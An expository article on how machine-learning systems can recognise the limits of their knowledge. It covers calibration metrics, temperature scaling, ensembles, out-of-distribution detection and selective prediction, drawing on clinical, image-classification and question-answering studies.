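# Calibration, selective prediction and out-of-distribution detection as parts of competent agency

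## What it means for a system to know its limits

A machine-learning system learns from examples that never cover everything it will meet in use. Several fields of research address this gap. Researchers who study calibration measure whether a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Those who study selective prediction let a system decline some questions and measure how accurate it is on the rest. Those who study out-of-distribution detection try to flag inputs that differ from the training examples. This work can help systems behave more carefully in situations that training did not cover.

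In a trial in Thailand, for example, Google Health equipped 11 clinics with a deep-learning system that screens for diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage that can cause blindness if not caught early. Nurses had been sending photographs of patients' eyes to a specialist elsewhere, which could take ten weeks; the new system could in principle return a result in ten minutes. Google had trained it on high-quality scans and built it to reject any image below a set quality. In the clinics, nurses photographed dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020).

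In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Emma Beede (2020), a Google researcher who observed the nurses at work, reports that the system labelled some blurred or dark photographs "ungradable". The trial's rules then automatically sent those patients to an ophthalmologist, which meant a visit to another clinic on another day. Nurses who saw no sign of disease in a rejected photograph thought the trip pointless, and some lost time retaking or editing pictures. The team then changed the rules so that eye specialists first reviewed the ungradable image alongside the patient's medical records.

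In such a situation, a competent system detects that something about the input is new, decides whether the novelty matters for the task, and takes a suitable fallback action in place of its normal behaviour. The Thai system detected poor photographs, but its decision about whether the flaws mattered was cruder, because it used one threshold for every clinic, while clinicians differ in what they can read from a flawed image. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) describes a tension between the model's quality thresholds and the images that a clinic short of resources can produce. The first fallback was safe but burdensome, and the remedy changed only the fallback.

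In *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a Thai trial that analysed 7,651 patients, regional retina specialists read every image as a safety measure. This extra caution protects patients even when the system fails to notice a problem, but it uses up much of the specialist time the system would otherwise save, and Thailand has about 200 retinal specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes.

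### Training data and what lies outside it

The *training distribution* is the process that generates a system's training examples. It determines which inputs appear, how often, and with which labels. *Dataset shift* is any difference between that distribution and the one the system encounters in use. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) separates two kinds. In a *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the right answer is still among the labels the system can give. For example, a retina photographed in a dim room is still either healthy or diseased. In a *semantic shift*, the inputs belong to classes that the training data never contained, so every available answer is wrong. An input drawn from a different distribution than the training data is *out-of-distribution*, or OOD.

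To *abstain* is to decline to answer or act, for instance by replying "I don't know" or passing the case to a person. *Coverage* is the share of inputs that a system answers. The Thai system rejected more than a fifth of the photographs, so its coverage was below 80%. Researchers report coverage together with the error rate on the answered inputs, because a system can get full coverage by answering everything and avoid all errors by answering nothing.

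### Unfamiliar, ambiguous or wrong

The designers of many systems use a single uncertainty score to represent three conditions, each of which can be true without the others: the input is unfamiliar, its label is ambiguous, or the system's answer is wrong.

Skin disease classifiers can fail on cases that are unfamiliar but not ambiguous. Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, used photographs of 26 common conditions, each with at least 100 cases, and 199 rarer ones, some with a single case. In the larger collection they drew from, the rare conditions together made up about a fifth of all cases. A classifier that can output only the 26 common names must give one of them to every rare condition, and it may assign that name a high probability, even when the photograph is sharp and the diagnosis is plain to a dermatologist. Roy and colleagues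 suggest that the model abstain as a fallback and defer to a clinician.

Familiar inputs can be ambiguous. Many pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, show objects from several of its classes. A classifier trained on ImageNet reasonably spreads its probability over several labels for such pictures, even though they come from the training distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested whether common uncertainty scores could tell these pictures from pictures of unseen classes. The scores ranked a random unseen-class picture as more uncertain than a random multi-object one only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Conversely, the classifier was roughly as uncertain on images of striped textures, which belonged to no training class, as on ordinary ImageNet photographs.

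Detecting that an input is out of distribution (OOD) is different from detecting that the answer is wrong, and for safety the second usually matters more. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) took a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes and brightened its test images step by step. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It is hard to say at which step the images become OOD. A detector that rejected every image at the first step would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one. The same classifier also mislabelled 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on, even though those images were in distribution.

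Guérin and colleagues then used each image's known source dataset to simulate a perfect OOD detector, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would catch. Even when the OOD images all belonged to unseen classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of the experiments. It did worse when the OOD images were distorted versions of familiar ones. The percentage depends on how many novel images the test contains. When novel inputs are rarer, familiar ones account for a larger share of the errors, so a perfect novelty detector catches a smaller share of them.

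Engineers can check these things separately. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, fitted three monitors to a program that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

- One compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the *operational design domain*, the conditions for which the designers built the system.
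- Another compares the brightness, saturation, entropy and edges of each image with those of the training images.
- The last inspects the network's internal values after it has processed the image, looking for signs of a faulty detection.

The first two checks give different results even on the training data. About 36% of the 12,212 training images fell outside the designers' operating conditions, and Dario and colleagues removed them before training. They also measure the loss of service that a monitor causes, which they call availability cost. In the Thai clinics, that loss meant travel and missed work for patients.

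### Uncertainty that more data would remove

A system may be unsure because the world is random (*aleatoric* uncertainty) or because the system lacks information (*epistemic* uncertainty). *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and the Swahili word "kichwa". Nobody can predict a fair coin, however many tosses they have seen. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can find out from a dictionary. Both people would say "50%", so the probability alone does not reveal which kind of uncertainty is present. The difference matters once the system can do more than answer, because looking things up helps with the word but not the coin.

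The boundary between randomness and missing information also depends on the set-up. Two classes may overlap when a system has one measurement of each object but separate cleanly when it has two, in which case the apparent randomness was due to the missing measurement.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) uses a small construction to show that "more data" is ambiguous. Suppose there are two kinds of input, A and B, and a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Labels on A-inputs are coin flips unrelated to the bit, while the label on every B-input equals the bit. If all the training data are A-inputs, even a million of them carry no information about the bit, so the uncertainty about B's label stays at exactly one bit. A single labelled B-input removes it. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that shrinks with more of the same data and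 a part that shrinks only with data from somewhere else.

Real training sets may contain a few B-inputs, and Young also analyzes that case, with some noise in the labels. The amount of data needed is inversely proportional to the share of B-inputs. If one training input in a million is of kind B, a predictor trained on ten thousand inputs learns practically nothing about B. As a fallback, collecting more ordinary experience would be wasted effort, while asking someone who has seen B would work at once. Calibration checks don't reveal the problem either. The hidden bit is 1 half the time, so a predictor that answers "50%" on B passes them all.

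### Scoring stated confidence

A system is *calibrated* if its answers at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary of how far it falls short is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). To compute it, sort N predictions into groups B₁, B₂, … of similar confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

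ECE = Σₛ (|Bₛ| / N) × |acc(Bₛ) − conf(Bₛ)|

Suppose a system makes 100 predictions at 0.9 confidence and gets 70 right, and makes another 100 at 0.6 and gets 60 right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.20 in the first group and zero in the second. Each group holds half the predictions, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.10.

A low ECE does not make a system useful. Suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have an eye disease, and a program reports "10% chance of disease" for every patient without analyzing the photograph. It always predicts "healthy" with 0.9 confidence, and it is right 90% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but its output gives the nurse no information about any particular patient. Ovadia and colleagues point out that in any classification task, always reporting the overall frequency of each label gives perfectly calibrated but uninformative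 predictions.

The *Brier score* does distinguish such a program from a good one. For one input x with K possible labels it is

BS = (1/K) Σᵧ (p(y|x) − tᵧ)²

where p(y|x) is the probability the system gives to label y, and tᵧ is 1 for the true label and 0 for the others. Averaged over many inputs, lower is better. With two labels it reduces to the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. If an event has true probability p and the system reports q, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The system controls only the second term, which is smallest when q = p. A score with this property, best in expectation for a forecaster that reports its true belief, is a *proper scoring rule*. In the ECE example, if there are just two labels, the overconfident group scores 0.25; had the system reported 0.7, the same predictions would have scored 0.21.

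In the clinic, the program that always reports 10% scores 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A better program correctly gives half the patients a 0% chance of disease and the other half 20%. It is just as well calibrated, but it scores 0.08, and the nurse can send half the patients home. Forecasters call the improvement of 0.01 *resolution*, the degree to which predictions for individual cases correctly depart from the overall average.

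Both measures are averages over a test set, so a good result holds only for inputs like those in the test set. Ovadia and colleagues found that image classifiers' calibration worsened as the images became less like the training data.

### What average-case training rewards

The same dependence on an average affects training itself. In the standard set-up, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman lay out, the aim is a model h with low *risk*, the average loss over the training distribution P:

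R(h) = ∫ ℓ(h(x), y) dP(x, y)

Here ℓ is the penalty for predicting h(x) when the truth is y, and in practice the designer minimises the average penalty over the training examples. Inputs that P never produces have no weight in this integral, so two models that agree on everything P produces have the same risk, even if one flags every strange input and the other labels it with 99% probability. Li and colleagues give the example of a classifier that separates cars from trucks. Nothing in its training rewards it for learning what distinguishes a dog from both, and if the dog happens to share some feature that distinguishes trucks from cars, the classifier may confidently answer "truck". Its behaviour on dogs is a by-product of its architecture, its earlier training and the features that happened to help with vehicles. On inputs that P does produce, the objective penalises unnecessary caution.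 If only correct answers earn credit, abstaining scores the same as an error, so even a poor guess has a higher expected score. A designer can penalise abstention less than error, which makes abstaining the better choice when confidence is low enough, but the model is still penalised each time it abstains on a question it would have got right.

One way round this is to include strange inputs in training. In *outlier exposure*, the designer adds a second set of images and penalises the model unless it spreads its probability evenly over all labels for each of them. Li and colleagues compared a classifier trained this way with an ordinary one. Outlier exposure improved the detection of unseen classes on most of their benchmarks, but it lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images under covariate shift, which still had a correct label. It did not improve the detection of handwritten digits, probably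 because they look so little like the photographs in the second set.

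## Image classifiers on corrupted and shifted data

Image classifiers are unusually well suited to testing whether confidence stays calibrated when the data changes. A researcher who blurs labelled photographs still knows the correct labels, and so can compare the classifier's confidence with its accuracy at each level of corruption.

Work on shifted images grew out of a finding about calibration on ordinary images. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared LeNet, a five-layer network designed in the 1990s, with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.165, compared with 0.049 for LeNet. Most of the other image and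 text classifiers in the study had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10.

The likely cause is the training loss, which is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label. This is a proper scoring rule, so with unlimited data it would produce calibrated networks. With a finite training set, a large network can learn to classify almost every training example correctly. It can then lower the loss further by pushing its confidence in those answers towards 1, and the extra confidence carries over to new images, where the network is right less often. Guo and colleagues observed this in one training run, in which the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the loss on the same images got worse. Calibration error was also higher in deeper and wider networks and in those with a weaker penalty on large weights, although the study does not claim to show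 that these features caused it.

### Temperature scaling

The remedy that Guo and colleagues recommended is very simple. The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each label, called a *logit*, and the *softmax* function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities. *Temperature scaling* divides every logit by a constant T first:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

An ordinary classifier has T = 1. If its logits for three labels are 4, 1 and 0, the first label gets a probability of about 0.94. With T = 2, the logits become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the same label gets about 0.74. The order of the labels stays the same, so the classifier gives the same answers with less confidence. To choose T, an engineer finds the value that gives the lowest loss on labelled images that the network did not train on. This search takes a fraction of a second.

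This one number cut the deep network's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013 on CIFAR-100, and a 152-layer network's ECE from 0.055 to 0.019 on ImageNet. More flexible corrections did no better on images, and one that re-weighted every pair of labels overfitted the small held-out set and raised ECE on CIFAR-100 to 0.255. So the networks' main fault was that they were overconfident by a fairly uniform amount. Guo and colleagues state that the correction depends on the training, held-out and test images all coming from the same distribution.

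### Eighty corruptions

Ovadia and colleagues dropped that condition. They took the test images of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a ten-class relative of CIFAR-100, and applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five intensities each. This gave 80 damaged versions of each test set, each a covariate shift. They compared these ways of producing a confidence:

- Plain softmax takes the probability straight from the network.
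- Temperature scaling uses a T fitted on undamaged images.
- Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random part of the network at each step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, showed how to get uncertainty estimates from it. In practice, the engineer leaves the random switching on after training and averages many predictions for each image.
- A *deep ensemble* is a set of networks, each trained separately from different random starting weights, whose probabilities the engineer averages. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed it as a source of uncertainty estimates, and Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks.
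- Variational inference learns a range of plausible values for each weight in place of a single value, and averages predictions over weights drawn from those ranges.

Ovadia and colleagues also tried versions of dropout and variational inference that take less computation because they apply only to the network's last layer. The table gives the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of the ECE across the damaged test sets. An upper quartile of 0.288 means that the ECE was at least 0.288 on a quarter of those test sets.

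| Method | CIFAR-10: lower | median | upper | ImageNet: lower | median | upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Variational inference | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – | – | – |
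| Last-layer dropout | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.065 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

Every method got worse as the damage increased. At the lower quartile, the ensemble was no better than temperature scaling on CIFAR-10, and dropout had the lowest figure on both datasets. The ensemble did best on badly damaged images, where its upper quartile was well under half that of plain softmax on CIFAR-10 and about a third of it on ImageNet. A developer who compared the methods only on clean or lightly damaged images could easily have picked one that does worse on badly damaged images. Full variational inference has no ImageNet figures because it was hard to get working on large datasets.

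An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, which alone might explain the result. To check, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in the plain and dropout networks and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration at medium and high levels of corruption. Most of the ensemble's benefit came from the first five members. An ensemble multiplies both computation and storage by its number of members, while dropout multiplies computation but requires storing only one network.

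The ranking did not hold for every kind of data. Ovadia and colleagues also trained a network to predict clicks on online advertisements, then simulated a changing market by replacing some of the categories in its input with random ones. The median ECE was 0.097 for the plain network, 0.100 for the ensemble and 0.085 for dropout. Temperature scaling worsened calibration, raising the median ECE to 0.113. The ensemble still had the best Brier score until the shift became severe.

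The hardest test used DNA sequences. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included 60 other classes, for which any answer would be wrong. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of their answers with at least 0.9 confidence were right. That percentage depends on how much of the mixture comes from the unfamiliar classes.

### Why one temperature cannot follow a shift

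Suppose that on clean images a network often produces the logits from the earlier example, 4, 1 and 0, and that its first choice is then right 74% of the time. Fitting on clean images gives T = 2 and a confidence of 0.74, which matches that accuracy. Now suppose that on blurred images the network produces the same logits but is right only half the time. Its confidence is still 0.74. Lowering it to 0.50 would require T = 5, but that would also lower the confidence on clean images to 0.50, which is far too low.

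Temperature scaling is a fixed function of the logits. The same T would still work on blurred images if blur lowered the logits in step with accuracy. The logits may fall somewhat, but accuracy tends to fall further, and the engineer cannot tell by how much from the clean images. Recent models have the same problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes tests of large pretrained models for satellite images, with temperatures fitted on clear scenes. On cloudy scenes, one model had an ECE of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after.

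### Why averaging separately trained networks helps

An ensemble's confidence depends partly on whether its members agree, which is information that a single temperature does not use. Suppose five networks must choose between "cat" and "dog". On a clear photograph, all five give "cat" a probability of 0.9, so the average is 0.9. On a blurred one, three give "cat" 0.9 and two give "dog" 0.9, so the average for "cat" is (3 × 0.9 + 2 × 0.1) / 5 = 0.58. Each network is as confident as before, but the ensemble is less confident because its members disagree.

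Ensemble members tend to disagree more on images that are less like the training data. They must all fit the same training images, so they make similar predictions on similar images. On very different images, the training data constrain their predictions less, and each member's random starting weights matter more. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained every member on the full training set and varied only the random starting weights and the order of examples. Training each member on a different random sample made the results worse because each member was then trained on only about 63% of the distinct examples.

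Averaging also improves accuracy. On ImageNet, the error rate fell from 22.2% for one network to 19.1% for five and 18.7% for ten. An ensemble therefore narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy by raising accuracy as well as lowering confidence.

Ensembles fail when their members make the same mistake. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and showed it letters. The networks disagreed more about letters that looked unlike any digit, but agreed most about the letter "I", which looks like a 1. Adding more networks of the same kind would not help with that letter, because they would all learn the same shape from the same data. Dropout did worse on the letters overall and labelled some of them very confidently. The predictions it averages all come from one set of trained weights, so they probably differ less.

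### Shifts that occur in practice

A deployed classifier is more likely to encounter images from a new camera, hospital or population than artificially blurred ones. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues studied such changes in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025). They trained 420 models on eight tasks, four of them medical. In one medical task, networks trained on chest X-rays from one collection had to classify X-rays from another. In the second, the mammography scanner changed, and in the third, the hospitals stained their tissue samples differently. The fourth resembled the Thai clinics' problem, since the networks had to grade diabetic retinopathy in photographs from other countries, taken with equipment that ranged from high-quality scanners to phone cameras. In one of the non-medical tasks, networks trained on photographs had to recognise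 objects in sketches and paintings.

Starting from a *foundation model*, a network already trained on a very large and varied collection of images, gave the clearest advantage. Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned such models for each task, and these were better calibrated under shift than models that started with random weights, whichever correction the researchers applied afterwards. A comparison of models of different sizes suggested that the earlier training, not the size of the network, was responsible. One plausible reason is that the earlier training may have included images from scanners or in drawing styles that were missing from the task's own training data. The fine-tuned models still benefited from further correction.

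For single models, the most effective correction was to add some irrelevant pictures to the set used for fitting the temperature. Roschewitz and colleagues used photographs of textures, and set the target output for each to an equal probability for every label. A set of textures about a tenth the size of the ordinary calibration set generally worked well. Unlike outlier exposure, this method changes only the correction, not the network. The same textures helped with X-rays and tissue slides, which look nothing like them.

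Temperature scaling offers an explanation for why textures improve confidence on X-rays. A network that gives confident answers on textures has a large loss on them, which a higher temperature reduces. Suppose the textures raise T from 2 to 3 in the earlier example, so that the logits 4, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.61. On blurred images, where the network is right half the time, the gap between confidence and accuracy shrinks from 0.24 to 0.11. On clean images, where it is right 74% of the time, the network goes from no gap to being underconfident by 0.13. The higher temperature lowers its confidence on all images without making it any better at telling blurred images from clean ones.

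Measurements by Roschewitz and colleagues fit this account. On five of the eight tasks, the methods that did best under shift often did worse on familiar images. But the gains under shift and the losses on familiar images were not always equal. Among the fine-tuned models, temperature scaling with textures gave the best average over familiar and shifted images on six of the eight tasks.

A more ambitious remedy gives each image its own temperature. One such method, energy-based calibration, computes the temperature from the overall size of the image's logits. It also uses texture images for fitting, and when Roschewitz and colleagues gave the same textures to the simpler methods, they found no significant difference between those methods and energy-based calibration. Another method adjusts the temperature according to how far the image lies from known examples in the network's internal representation.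 It helped considerably on the mammograms, did little on many of the other tasks, and made some corrections worse on the tissue slides. A per-image temperature could in principle follow a shift, but only if the measure of how unusual an image is rises when accuracy falls, and these results suggest that it often does not.

Roschewitz and colleagues also found that ensembles of three randomly chosen models were better calibrated under shift than their individual members, with or without other corrections. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best results. Adding textures to the calibration set had helped single models but often harmed ensembles, perhaps because averaging already lowers confidence and the textures lowered it too far.

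The order of the steps also mattered. Fitting a temperature for each member before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while averaging first and then fitting one temperature gave better calibration on familiar images. This is probably because averaging members that are each well calibrated on familiar images tends to make the ensemble underconfident on those images, which helps offset overconfidence on harder ones. Fitting the temperature after averaging removes that underconfidence.

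### Lower confidence can be less informative

Designers can also discourage high confidence during training. *Label smoothing* lowers the target probability for the correct label slightly below 1 and spreads the remainder over all the labels. *Entropy regularisation* rewards more spread-out predictions. Roschewitz and colleagues found that, without any correction after training, combining the two methods gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks.

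Label smoothing can reduce calibration error, but it may leave a network's wrong answers looking almost as confident as its right ones. *On Deep Neural Network Calibration by Regularization and Its Impact on Refinement* (Singh, Bay and colleagues, 2021) measured this separation as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation 1. On CIFAR-10.1, a new set of photographs collected by the same procedure as CIFAR-10, label smoothing cut the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.113 to 0.068, but separation fell from 0.86 to 0.77. On a new version of the ImageNet test set, ECE fell from 0.081 to 0.036 and separation only from 0.85 to 0.84. Singh and colleagues suspect that separation fell less there because ImageNet networks fit their training data less closely.

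For a clinic that sends its least confident cases to a specialist, the separation between right and wrong answers by confidence matters more than the ECE, because the specialist will see fewer of the wrong answers if they are spread among the confident ones. The Brier score should in principle reflect poor separation, but on CIFAR-10.1 it improved slightly with label smoothing because the gain in calibration outweighed the loss of resolution. Singh and colleagues did not test label smoothing combined with entropy regularisation, so their result is a reason to check the separation in models trained with both, but it does not show how good that separation is.

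### Newer architectures

The networks that Guo and colleagues tested in 2017 were mostly *convolutional*, meaning that they scan an image with small filters. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured 180 models from 16 families and found that the problem had not continued in later designs, at least on familiar images. Some of the most accurate models were also among the best calibrated. MLP-Mixer and the Vision Transformer, which adapts a design first used for language, did especially well, and neither uses convolutions. The calibration of these two families still worsened on corrupted images, but more slowly than that of the older families.

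Larger models in a family tended to be slightly worse calibrated on familiar images and better calibrated on heavily corrupted ones. Roschewitz and colleagues saw no such benefit from size among the models they trained from scratch, whose calibration tended to worsen as they got larger. Most of the large models in the earlier study had been trained on much bigger datasets, which may explain the difference.

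The two studies' findings on pretraining seem to conflict, but they can both be true because the studies made different comparisons. Minderer and colleagues compared convolutional networks pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. After temperature scaling, one network's ECE on ordinary ImageNet pictures was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 respectively. This comparison used familiar images and varied only the amount of pretraining. The later study compared foundation models with networks that had no pretraining, and also tested shifted images.

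Small differences in ECE are somewhat unreliable. A perfectly calibrated network that makes ten predictions at 0.7 confidence will often get six or eight right, and ECE counts the difference from seven as an error. Using more groups increases this false error because each group contains fewer predictions. The false error also tends to be larger for less accurate models. In one family of models, Minderer and colleagues could make the more accurate models look either better or worse calibrated by changing the number of groups.

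They also asked how much the differences matter to a user who can abstain. They compared two models from one family. One had an error rate 0.08 lower, and the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. They assigned a penalty to each wrong answer and each abstention, and the more accurate model had the lower overall penalty at all abstention rates up to 70%.

### What happens when a model starts out too cautious

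*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports that current models are often underconfident on familiar images, and that their ECE can fall substantially under a shift. This can happen even if their confidence doesn't respond to the shift. Suppose a model assigns 0.7 confidence to its predictions and is right 80% of the time. If a new camera reduces its accuracy to 70%, the model becomes perfectly calibrated with no change in its confidence. A further drop in accuracy would make it overconfident. To find out whether confidence responds to a shift, researchers need to see confidence and accuracy separately at several levels of corruption.

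Researchers are still looking for a method that improves calibration on shifted images without worsening it on familiar ones. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) proposes removing fine detail from training images so that the network relies more on shapes, which change less from one setting to another. The method then adjusts each training step so that, to a first approximation, it does not worsen calibration on familiar images. This approach assumes that shifts mostly affect fine detail, which is reasonable for noise or a new scanner but less so for a new population of patients.

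In these studies, calibration usually gets worse under shift, except in models that start out underconfident. How much worse depends heavily on the method. On the ImageNet corruptions, the upper-quartile ECE was 0.053 for the ensemble and 0.164 for the plain network. No method has removed the problem. In the 2026 satellite tests, ensembles still had a large error under cloud, and the best alternative, a final layer that models uncertainty with a *Gaussian process*, roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud. An engineer who uses familiar images to set a threshold for abstaining therefore cannot assume it will give the same error rate after a shift, and needs some labelled examples from the new setting to find out.

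## A question-answering system that may decline

A system that can abstain needs a rule for when to do so. The standard rule dates from the 1950s, when engineers were designing machines to read printed characters, which were sometimes too worn or smudged to read reliably. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, treated the choice between reading a character and rejecting it as a problem of minimising expected loss.

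### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs c. If the system's best answer has probability p of being right, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. Answering is therefore no worse than abstaining when 1 − p ≤ c, or

p ≥ 1 − c

With c = 0.2, the system should answer only if it has at least an 80% chance of being right. Its chances on five questions might be 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.60 and 0.40. Answering all five gives an expected loss of 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.40 + 0.60 = 1.45, and declining all five gives a loss of 1.00. Under Chow's rule, the system answers the first two and declines the rest, which gives an expected loss of 0.05 + 0.15 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.80.

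The rule requires the true probability, so it depends on calibration. If an overconfident system reports 0.85 for the third question, where its real chance of being correct is 0.75, it will answer with an expected loss of 0.25, although declining would have limited the loss to 0.20.

In many applications nobody can name a sensible c. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver. A designer can instead set a maximum error rate for the answered inputs, or a minimum coverage. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proves that these aims lead to the same strategy as a fixed cost, which is to abstain when the expected loss of the best answer is above a cutoff. Only the value of the cutoff differs, except that the system may also need to choose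 at random for inputs that fall exactly on it.

### Guaranteeing an error rate

Raising the cutoff lowers the error rate but also reduces coverage. If the system answers only the question it is most confident about out of the five, its coverage is 20% and its expected error rate is 5%. Adding the others in order of confidence raises the error rate to 10%, 15%, 21% and then 29% at full coverage. A plot of error rate against coverage is called a *risk-coverage curve*. The curve depends only on how the system ranks its answers, so halving every stated confidence would leave it unchanged.

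Geifman and El-Yaniv used this trade-off to give image classifiers a guaranteed error rate. Their procedure needs a trained network, a target error rate and a separate set of labelled images. It tries a confidence threshold, then counts the images above it, m, and the network's errors among them, k. An upper bound b on the true error rate comes from solving

Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(m, j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of m. The left side is the probability of k or fewer errors among m images if the true error rate were b. With δ = 0.001, b is a rate so high that a result this good would occur only once in a thousand samples. For 1,000 images and no errors, the equation becomes (1 − b)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.001, which gives b ≈ 0.007. If b is below the target, the procedure lowers the threshold to answer more images. Otherwise, it raises the threshold. The procedure divides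 δ among the thresholds because it tries several.

On CIFAR-10, Geifman and El-Yaniv started from a network with an overall error rate of about 6.5% and set a target of 1%. The resulting system classified 79% of the test images and got 0.9% of those wrong. On ImageNet, which was harder, a 50-layer network had to decline about 74% of the images to meet a target of 2%.

The proof works for any confidence score, although a poor one reduces coverage. It assumes that the labelled images and the later ones are drawn independently from the same distribution, so the guarantee no longer holds under a shift such as blur.

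### Questions from outside the training set

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, tested how well a system abstains when that assumption fails. They trained BERT, an early language model, to answer a question by picking out a span of text from an accompanying passage. All the training questions came from SQuAD, a collection based on Wikipedia. The test mixed 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from one of five other collections, which used news stories, web snippets or other kinds of question.

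BERT answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, and between 18% and 48% of those in the other collections. The system therefore needed to decline outside questions more often than SQuAD questions, but declining all of them would have lost many correct answers.

The obvious confidence score is the probability the model gives its preferred answer. This score was lower on questions from outside SQuAD, but not by enough. When it was 0.6, the model was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD and 45% of the time elsewhere, so no single threshold on the score can suit both groups. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.4 for abstaining, a system that trusts the score will answer in both cases. Its expected penalty on the outside question is 0.55, so it should have declined.

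Kamath and colleagues left the model unchanged and trained a second, much smaller program, called a calibrator, to predict whether each answer was right. The calibrator was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. Its inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the model's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions that the model had not trained on and 1,600 questions from one outside collection. The test used a different outside collection, so the calibrator's training included some unfamiliar questions but none from the outside collection used in the test. The table gives averages over all 20 pairings of outside collections.

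| Source of the confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| The same, with the outside questions added to the model's training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and outside questions | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Average of 30 dropout runs | 57.5% | 29.6% |
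| Calibrator with dropout and outside questions | 60.0% | 35.0% |
| Perfect ranking of the model's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

The last row shows the maximum coverage possible given the model's accuracy. The model was right on about 60% of the mixture, so it could answer at most about 75% of the questions and still be 80% accurate. The calibrator raised coverage at 80% accuracy from 48.2% to 56.1%, less than a third of the way to that maximum. The outside questions added only 2.4 points of this gain, and the rest came from having a calibrator at all. Averaging dropout runs did slightly better with no outside data, but took 30 times the computation.

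The outside questions helped most when they resembled the ones in the test. Two collections built on web snippets helped each other, but none of the others helped much with HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Passage length was also an important input to the calibrator. Without it, coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 51.7%. Passages differ greatly in length between collections, so the calibrator may have been partly using length to identify which collection a question came from. Length would not help it detect a new kind of question whose passages were of familiar length.

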